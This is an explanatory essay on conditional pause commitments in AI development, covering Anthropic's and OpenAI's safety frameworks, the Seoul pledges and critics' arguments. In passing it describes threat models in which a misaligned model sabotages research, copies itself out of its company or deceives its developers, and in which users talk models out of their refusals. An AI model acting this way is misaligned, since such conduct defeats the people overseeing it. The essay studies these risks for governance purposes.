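# Conditional pause commitments in AI development: can safety tests make companies stop?

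## What a conditional pause commitment is and what it must do to work

A conditional pause commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to stop developing or deploying its models if a stated condition is met, and to stay stopped until stated safeguards are in place. The condition is usually a test result showing that a new model can do something dangerous and that the company's existing protections are too weak for it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Such policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. They began as voluntary documents, and people still disagree about whether a voluntary promise can make a company stop when stopping is expensive.

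A conditional pause commitment lets a company avoid choosing now between relying on research and stopping development, a choice nobody yet knows how to make. The right choice depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. If alignment is easy, research is enough and a stop only delays the benefits of AI. If it is hard, research may not finish in time, and someone has to be able to stop. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six months before the company's first policy, describes a range of scenarios. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but can be prevented with enough focused scientific work. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable, and so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". For scenarios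 slightly less pessimistic than that, the company proposed putting everyone's effort into safety research "and halting AI progress in the meantime".

A conditional pause makes stopping depend on what research finds, so a company need not decide in advance which of these worlds it is in. But the worst worlds may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, as Anthropic pointed out in the same essay. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to act as if it might be in a pessimistic world until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. A conditional pause is more permissive by default. Development continues until a test raises an alarm, and only then must the company show that its safeguards are good enough. The evidence has still not settled which world companies are in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well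 enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with the evaluation nonprofit METR in 2023 to make the public case for these policies, described their general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards ready if its model turns out to have a specified capability, and to delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. The promise to delay makes the commitment a conditional pause rather than only a list of precautions.

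In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire". A model reaches it when it can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In the primer, he roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. With the model's help, the person would have a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent.

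The ideal test would give such people the model and some basic equipment and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run it, because it would mean producing and releasing weapons. Evaluators can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute for the pathogen. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model over chat, to learn at which steps advice helps most. In 2024 they mostly used much cheaper tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to replace a weapons adviser, but doing well on them doesn't show whether it could, so easy tests stop being reassuring as models improve.

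For that situation, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One such test would have the model guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as building the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to check. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

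The commitment also sets out safeguards. The company may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the weapons advice out of it, which a "red team" tests by trying to get that advice. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both conditions were hard to meet in 2024. Users could talk models out of their refusals, and anyone who held the weights could completely undo the refusal training.

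If the company cannot meet these conditions, it should not deploy or even store the model until it can. A company that must not store a model has little reason to finish training it, so Karnofsky expected the commitment to mean pausing development at the first warning signs. This requires a buffer, with the warning threshold set somewhat below the level of real danger. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, scheduled tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale, and aimed for a sixfold buffer so that a model would not pass the danger level between tests during training.

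Conditional pause commitments appealed to people with very different views of AI risk. Those who expected dangerous models soon could expect strong safeguards soon, while those who thought the danger was remote were agreeing to little more than the cost of testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the approach "worldview-agnostic" because its restrictions apply only once there is evidence that they are needed.

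A conditional pause commitment does not suit every risk. Karnofsky left out risks that build up through many small incidents, and risks that a company can remove cheaply, since it can do so now. Among the remaining risks, the *Sketch* focuses on those with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. Its six candidate thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and AI that can do the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost.

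That research threshold is closest to the alignment problem, and the "then" half of the commitment is weakest there. A company knows roughly what an adequate safeguard against giving weapons advice would look like. But Karnofsky wrote that the science of detecting and controlling a model's pursuit of its own goals was young, and that it was unclear how or when anyone could do it reliably. A company that promises to wait for a safeguard nobody knows how to build is accepting a delay with no foreseeable end, which is a far greater burden than waiting a few months while engineers improve a filter.

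### Stopping training, internal use or release

Companies use the word "pause" for stopping a model's training, its use by their own staff, or its release to the public. Stopping only one of these leaves some dangers in place. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why withholding release is not enough. Withholding release keeps a model away from malicious customers, but it doesn't prevent a thief from stealing the weights, an employee from secretly misusing the model, or a misaligned model from sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company while staff are using it. A ban on internal use would address the employee's misuse and much of the danger from a misaligned model, but the weights could still be stolen.

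Training is the hardest of these activities to reverse. A company can withdraw a model from customers or from its own staff, which ends the risk from that use. But METR noted that once a model has been trained, its weights can be stolen even if no further training occurs. A company can therefore test a finished model before deciding whether to pause its release, but it has to pause training before the dangerous model exists, based on forecasts and early warnings, which are easier to dispute.

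Written policies have distinguished between pausing deployment and pausing development. OpenAI's first framework, as Karnofsky read it, required a pause in deployment at a "high" rating unless safeguards lowered the risk, and a pause in further development only at a "critical" rating. METR's surveys of company policies also treat halting deployment and halting development as separate elements. Training pauses do happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

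### Halting capacity

A trigger is of little use if the company cannot stop. Halting capacity is the authority, technical means and willingness to stop AI development and to stay stopped for as long as the danger requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar idea at a global scale, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting on demand. The report favors an eventual global halt, but it presents the switch as something that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want.

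Someone must first have the authority to order the stop. Early company frameworks let the board of directors see test results and key decisions, but this leaves the decision inside the company. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Until a government takes up that role, only people inside the company can order a stop, and doing so would set back their own company.

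It must also be possible to carry out the order to pause. Within one company, this means knowing which training runs and AI agents are active and being able to shut them all down. Across many companies and countries, it is much harder. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed 35 technical measures that governments might use and rated how ready each one was. Fifteen, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers, were rated high, meaning they faced no technological hurdles. Twelve were rated medium, including defining capability thresholds, which every conditional pause depends on. The eight rated low included chips that can verify their own location and hardware that enforces limits on use, neither of which had a working prototype. The three researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,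 warned that governments must build these tools before they need them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

A company's willingness to pause is harder to inspect than its equipment. Karnofsky wanted companies to adopt these commitments, but he did not expect voluntary ones to keep them from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thought regulation would have to follow. Transformer predicted that companies would ignore promises that nobody made them keep. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that without global coordination, companies and governments will make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026).

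A company that stops may achieve little if its rivals carry on. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says a company that is ahead can "burn a lead", spending its margin on safety work without falling behind, but only for as long as the margin lasts. A company that stops with no margin is "dropping out of the race", and whoever stays in the race still poses the original danger. Anthropic also thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* adds that, in Anthropic's view, the labs would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

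Karnofsky's primer allowed for an escape clause, or competitor exception, under which a company may drop its commitment if a less careful rival is close to building something more capable. The clause makes the commitment easier to sign, but the commitment may then lapse in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

### An illustrative calculation

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* illustrates how these parts depend on one another with an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime (safety research), a weak flashlight to spot it (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the path is clear (restraint). Better risk evaluation doesn't help developers who continue regardless of what it finds. Carlsmith also observes that AI development involves many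 actors, so a careful developer may still be exposed to the risks a careless one takes.

A little arithmetic makes the dependence plainer. Suppose that alignment is hard, so that a company which simply carries on will end in catastrophe. Then

protection = d × c × s

where d is the chance that tests detect the danger in time, c is the chance that the company stops once they have, and s is the chance that its stop is enough to prevent the catastrophe, because rivals stop too or because the time gained lets research catch up. Each chance takes the earlier steps as given, so the multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another. The figures below are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

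| Case | d | c | s | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Better tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Stop more likely to suffice | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Both improvements | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

With the starting values, the commitment prevents catastrophe in 14 of every 100 hard worlds, although each factor looks respectable on its own. Perfect tests would raise that only to 20, because the company ignores half the alarms and more than half of its stops fail anyway. On these numbers, making a stop more likely to suffice would help more, and that mostly means getting rivals to stop too. The gain could be larger than the table shows, since a company that expects its rivals to stop has less reason to ignore an alarm. If the chance that the company heeds an alarm (c) rose to 0.7 and the chance that a stop suffices (s) rose to 0.8, the commitment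 would prevent catastrophe in 39 of every 100 hard worlds without any improvement in the tests.

The value of d is also open to doubt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Better prompting or an unforeseen use may bring out more, and nobody can be certain how much more. A company can compensate by lowering its alarm threshold, but it will then stop unnecessarily more often.

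That matters in the worlds where alignment is easy. Let p be the chance that alignment is hard, f the chance of a false alarm when it is easy, L the loss from a catastrophe and K the cost of a needless stop. Ignoring the cost of delay in the hard worlds, the commitment is worth having if

p × d × c × s × L > (1 − p) × f × c × K

If a company is as likely to obey a false alarm as a true one, its resolve, c, appears on both sides and cancels. Greater resolve then increases a commitment's net benefit or net harm, but doesn't change which it is. With p and f both at 0.2 and the starting values for d and s, the catastrophe has to be about 2.9 times as harmful as the needless stop. Lowering the alarm threshold might raise d to 0.9 but double f to 0.4, which would raise the required ratio to about 4.4. A stop of a few months easily meets either requirement if the catastrophe is anything like human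 extinction.

For a stop of many years, K is much larger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions the paper tests, the best course is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. The analysis counts only the interests of people now alive, some of whom would die of other causes during a delay. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations is a serious omission, and favors waiting longer. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1 percent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from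 misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith expects research to achieve that yearly reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades, and warns against demanding near-proof of safety before work resumes. A company that promises to stop therefore also has to decide what evidence would justify starting again.

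## 2023: the first policies and the dispute over whether they were pauses

The best-known call for a pause in 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, regardless of how any model did on safety tests. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but the six months ended in September without a pause.

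A pause of that kind starts at once, whatever the tests show, so it appeals mainly to people who already think the danger is close. ARC Evals, which later became METR, wanted a policy that skeptics could accept too. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on September 26, 2023, the team asked each developer to state how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would also say how the developer would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. For the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, ARC Evals thought a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause, because the necessary protections could require advances in basic science.

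The proposal's competitor exception let a company keep scaling if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. ARC Evals edited the page in October, after readers objected that the page might make voluntary policies look like a substitute for regulation. The edited page describes these policies as a first step that companies could take themselves.

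"Responsible scaling policy" was a general term at first, but Anthropic used it as the title of its own policy, and "RSP" now usually means that document.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its RSP into effect on September 19, a week before ARC Evals published the general proposal. Anthropic still credited ARC Evals with the idea. The policy covers catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

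ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as chess programs. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model in ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to give an attacker much practical help. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

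Anthropic judged a model by what it could do after a little extra training, costing up to 1 percent of the original training cost. That is almost certainly enough to remove a model's refusals, so teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests could not keep it below ASL-3. Anthropic measured risk against search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models to avoid a race to the bottom, so a company could not excuse its model by saying that rival models were just as dangerous.

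Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained or stored a model. For ASL-3, that meant security good enough that terrorists and criminal hackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. For ASL-3, that meant world-class experts had tried for at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject to extract seriously useful help, and had failed.

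An appendix contains a draft test for autonomy. It has five tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden behavior in an open-source model. The model gets ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and the test flags a model that passes at least half the tasks. A single success counts as a pass because Anthropic reasoned that engineers could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten. The rule is cautious, but it can still miss such a model. If the tries are independent, a model with exactly a one-in-ten chance on every try has about a 65 percent chance of passing any given task and about a 77 percent chance of passing at least three of the five, so the test would fail to flag it nearly one time in four.

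Besides testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic promised a round of tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The fourfold interval works only if the sixfold buffer is real. A model that falls just short of the warning line at one test will have four times the effective compute by the next. If the danger begins at six times, training can grow by another factor of 1.5 while staff run the tests. If the buffer were only threefold, the model could pass the danger level before the next test. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and thought the risk was minimal. It had also finished one round of tests three days late.

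In the policy's central sentence, Anthropic commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures. "Scaling" includes gains from better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the company could not avoid a pause by making smaller models more capable.

The policy also sets out what happens when a model triggers a warning test. If the containment measures for the next level are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they are not, it pauses training and investigates. If staff decide that the test was too cautious and the model is not close to being dangerous, Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes training. If the model is close, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If the model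 has already passed the danger level, Anthropic locks down the weights, and senior executives meet to decide whether to delete them.

On paper, Anthropic's policy was a real pause commitment that covered training as well as release. But Anthropic ran the tests, decided whether an alarm was false and wrote the replacement tests. It could also change the policy with the approval of its board of directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees could choose some of the directors. Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it but did not need the agreement of a regulator or any other outside body.

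Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay between training and release. Its partners would keep access to the models they already had, so a pause would not have cut off the company's existing sales.

### OpenAI's separate limits for release and development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. It planned to score the risk in each area before and after applying safeguards. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said, "We really need to have science," in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

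The first score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. The second set the limits Karnofsky had picked out. A high score blocked release, but only a critical score stopped further development.

Those limits are far apart. In the weapons category, a high score can mean that the model gives someone with an introductory biology course enough help to create a weapon. A critical score can mean that it gives anyone enough help, or that it enables an expert to develop something comparable to the most dangerous known biological agents. In the autonomy category, a model that can do AI research entirely by itself scores critical, because OpenAI thought such a model might set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. A company that waits for that score before stopping has already built the model it was worried about. OpenAI said it would forecast risks so that it could prepare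 safeguards in advance, so the limit on development depended on the accuracy of those forecasts.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | At least every twofold increase in effective compute |
| No release if | Deployment measures for the model's level are not ready | Risk is still high or critical after safeguards |
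| No further training if | A warning test triggers and containment measures are not ready | Risk is still critical after safeguards |

*OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first praised the framework, then retracted most of the praise after a closer look at the risk thresholds and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower them in the final version. Anthropic's policy was stricter about training. It required a pause if a model could give serious help with weapons and better security was not ready. OpenAI's policy was more specific about how much risk could remain at release.

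### How Anthropic expected its policy to work

Anthropic presented the pause as a commercial incentive to do safety research. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 submission to the British government, calls the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the commitment, a company that wants to train its next model must first solve the safety problems standing in its way. Anthropic hoped that other leading labs would adopt the same rule.

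Anthropic (2026) later described four effects it had hoped its policy would have. The first was an "internal forcing function" that would lead staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching or training a model, and to build them faster. The second was a race to the top, in which other companies would introduce similar policies that might become industry standards or inform laws. The third was more agreement about risk. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. The fourth was government help at the policy's highest levels, where one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve the safeguards Anthropic had in mind, such as protection against misuse by states.

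The promise to stop depended most on those last two hopes, which Anthropic said in 2026 had mostly not come true. Above ASL-3, the company might have to stay stopped until governments acted.

### Whether a conditional pause was a pause

In the autumn of 2023, people worried about extreme risks from AI argued over whether to support these policies or demand an immediate halt. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for companies' policies to include that condition. Someone with no such condition, he argued, wants a permanent stop. Hubinger sympathized with that position but thought it unrealistic, because companies and governments are more willing to give up possible future gains than present ones.

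In Hubinger's plan, companies first promise to stop at particular levels of capability, and governments then turn those promises into law. Meanwhile, researchers learn to examine a model's inner workings well enough to rule out that it is deceiving its developers. Once models are capable of taking control from humans, a company must pass that kind of examination or stop scaling until it can. Hubinger believed that careful work could establish what a model was able to do. Nobody yet knew how to test reliably what it would try to do, so he wanted policies to leave an explicit gap for that test.

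Critics considered that gap the most important part. *Taking control* (2023), a report on preventing human extinction from AI, points out that Anthropic admitted it did not know what safeguards ASL-4 systems would need. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue between Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, one of them called the RSP "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", though he thought this was probably acceptable.

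Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that under the new policies, companies would build stronger systems by default and stop under vaguely stated conditions. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he wrote that there was currently no responsible way to scale frontier AI. He wanted companies to stay at their current level by default and to state in advance what would count as a real need to go further. He still thought it was good for companies to say when they would pause. He assessed six companies' submissions to the British government, ranked Anthropic's first, and judged none of them close to adequate.

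Soares expected the tests to work and the difficulties to come afterward. In his scenario, the leading labs announce that they cannot proceed safely while small research groups are close behind them. He doubted that the labs would find the problems easy to resolve, and he saw no plan for what to do if the problems proved hard. In the discussion of the essay on LessWrong, where it was titled *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, one reader agreed that the burden of proof had to shift and hoped regulation would shift it.

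The reply to Hubinger that holds up best came in early 2025, more than a year later. A reviewer wrote that his post seemed mostly reasonable in retrospect, but that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer thought the same policies might deserve the post's title if international regulation backed them. The reviewer no longer saw a likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time, and noted that Anthropic had not yet written its ASL-4 requirements. Hubinger answered that government action had always been part of his plan. The post does include it, but the title makes a stronger claim for the policies than the plan supports.

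### Whether voluntary promises would lead to law

Holden Karnofsky would have chosen a global pause immediately if it had been up to him. In *We're not ready*, he estimated a 10 to 90 percent chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or a similar outcome, if companies developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

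Karnofsky hesitated because of the possibility of a "partial pause". If governments banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If only some countries had a ban, researchers might move to countries without one. He guessed that a US law capping training runs at about their current size would still be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement. But he guessed that a cap made by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next administration was likely to overturn it.

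Karnofsky proposed conditional pauses as a compromise that skeptics could also accept, and he expected broader agreement to make good regulation easier to pass. He recognized that governments might treat the voluntary policies as sufficient, but thought the risk was fairly low. He reasoned that lawmakers would treat industry's promises as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, and that if there was little support, having any pause in industry standards would be valuable. His reasoning in both cases depends on companies keeping the pause in their policies.

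Some readers thought Karnofsky was too pessimistic about an immediate pause. One pointed to surveys suggesting the public would support a strongly enforced global pause, and argued that moral stigma could shut down the industry without formal regulation. Another reader doubted that this support would last through a long hardware freeze, which could effectively dismantle companies like the chip designer Nvidia.

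Paul Christiano, who had contributed much of the thinking behind ARC Evals' proposal, gave the most optimistic estimate. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he argued that very good policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought companies could then either manage the danger or pause. He saw a well over 90 percent chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe.

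A tenfold reduction in risk means preventing nine out of ten catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Even if tests gave timely warning of 95 percent of all these potential catastrophes, companies would still have to respond successfully to about 95 percent of the warnings, by fixing the problem or by stopping for long enough. In the dialogue between Habryka and Greenblatt, one of them guessed that a fivefold reduction was more achievable. Christiano said that even a tenfold reduction could leave a 1 percent risk of extinction, and that people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible".

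Christiano did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation. He supported them partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it less likely. One critic replied that they would make it less likely, because companies would lobby governments to adopt the companies' own risk framework, which would create an appearance of safety and let them keep scaling.

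Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, made a more detailed version of this argument in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. In established dangerous industries, he wrote, a company defines how much risk is acceptable and then has to show that its risk is lower. US nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to suffer core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the real world on its own, without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If something went wrong, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for their own estimates of the annual probability of extinction from an ASL-3 system, and their answers ranged from above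 1 percent to 5 percent. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence for those numbers, but it shows how differently people could read "unlikely".

Campos also attacked ARC Evals' competitor exception, which he called a "white knight clause". He argued that every AI company believes it is more responsible than some of its rivals, so every company could find a reason to use the exception. *Taking control* likewise objects that a company worried about a competitor could break its policy at its own discretion. This objection fits ARC Evals' proposal better than it fits the RSP, in which Anthropic foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments.

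Campos predicted that companies would push for weak versions of these policies by arguing that pausing was unrealistic or would harm innovation. Campos also expected policymakers to write the weak versions into law, because they would have trouble telling weak policies from strong ones when neither kind put a number on the risk. One reader replied that nearly everyone already agreed the existing policies were insufficient, and that the important question was whether adopting them would make stronger rules easier to pass later. The reader thought it would, and expected many more opportunities to revise the rules as AI became economically important. Campos thought dangerous systems might arrive before governments had time to revise the rules.

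He suggested that companies make a different conditional promise in the meantime. Each would publish the measures it thought sufficient to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, and commit to following them if every other lab above a certain size did the same. The agreement would need reliable enforcement and the government's permission under antitrust law. A company could sign this without fear of stopping alone, but it would not have to stop until all its large rivals had signed too.

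## 2024 to mid-2025: wider adoption, looser triggers and exceptions for competitors

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to build or release models whose risks they could not contain. The British and South Korean governments announced these Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Unlike the agreement Campos had proposed, the Seoul pledge applied to each signatory regardless of what the others did.

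Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR noted in August 2024 that only three of the sixteen had published a detailed one before the Seoul summit in May. These were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had released its Frontier Safety Framework earlier in May.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's public archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the wording of the commitments. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can bring the risk below those thresholds, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at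 all".

The pledge covered development as well as release, and it had no competitor exception. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach as the science developed if it explained the change publicly. Four major developers had made an earlier voluntary promise, at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

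### What the signatories published

Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

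Not every published framework included a promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. The Seoul pledge covers both, but only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

The conditions also varied widely in strength. Microsoft made one of the plainest commitments, saying that if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until it could. Amazon promised only to withhold deployment. NVIDIA qualified for METR's count with a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. Magic, a small coding-AI company, promised to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had tests for dangerous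 capabilities ready. This trigger is unusual because the company would stop for lack of a test rather than because of a bad result.

xAI put numbers on its conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than a promise to keep risk acceptable, but a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would still pass.

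Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. If "uniquely" means that no other model or tool offers the same help, the promise could stop applying once a rival released a comparable model, and Meta would not need to invoke any exception.

Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes the company foresees. By December 2025 the framework had reached version 3.0, with levels for misuse, misalignment and automating machine-learning research. Before the company releases a model that has reached a level, staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a given use, and the company's "appropriate governance function" must judge it adequate. For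 models that can automate research, the same rule covers large-scale internal use.

METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, but the company wrote them as conditions for continuing. It considers further development acceptable "if, for example", safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level and security is adequate. The company only implies that development would otherwise stop, and the words "for example" leave room for other grounds for continuing.

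### How Anthropic changed its triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), known as RSP 2.0, took effect on October 15, 2024. Unlike the first version, it uses "AI Safety Level" only for a set of safeguards, and a separate capability threshold determines when a model needs the next set. The policy initially had two such thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crosses the other if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress.

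To define "dramatically", Anthropic estimated that the computing power used for frontier training grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed roughly a factor of 3. Together, these factors multiply to about 35 a year. A model would cross the threshold if it brought about two years of such progress, roughly a thousandfold increase, in one year.

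The new research threshold partly replaced an older one. Under the first policy, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. In RSP 2.0, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks, similar in length to the earlier ones, became a "checkpoint". When a model reached it, Anthropic would test further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. It would also aim to meet the ASL-3 security standard "or be close to meeting" it. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that these abilities did not call for ASL-3.

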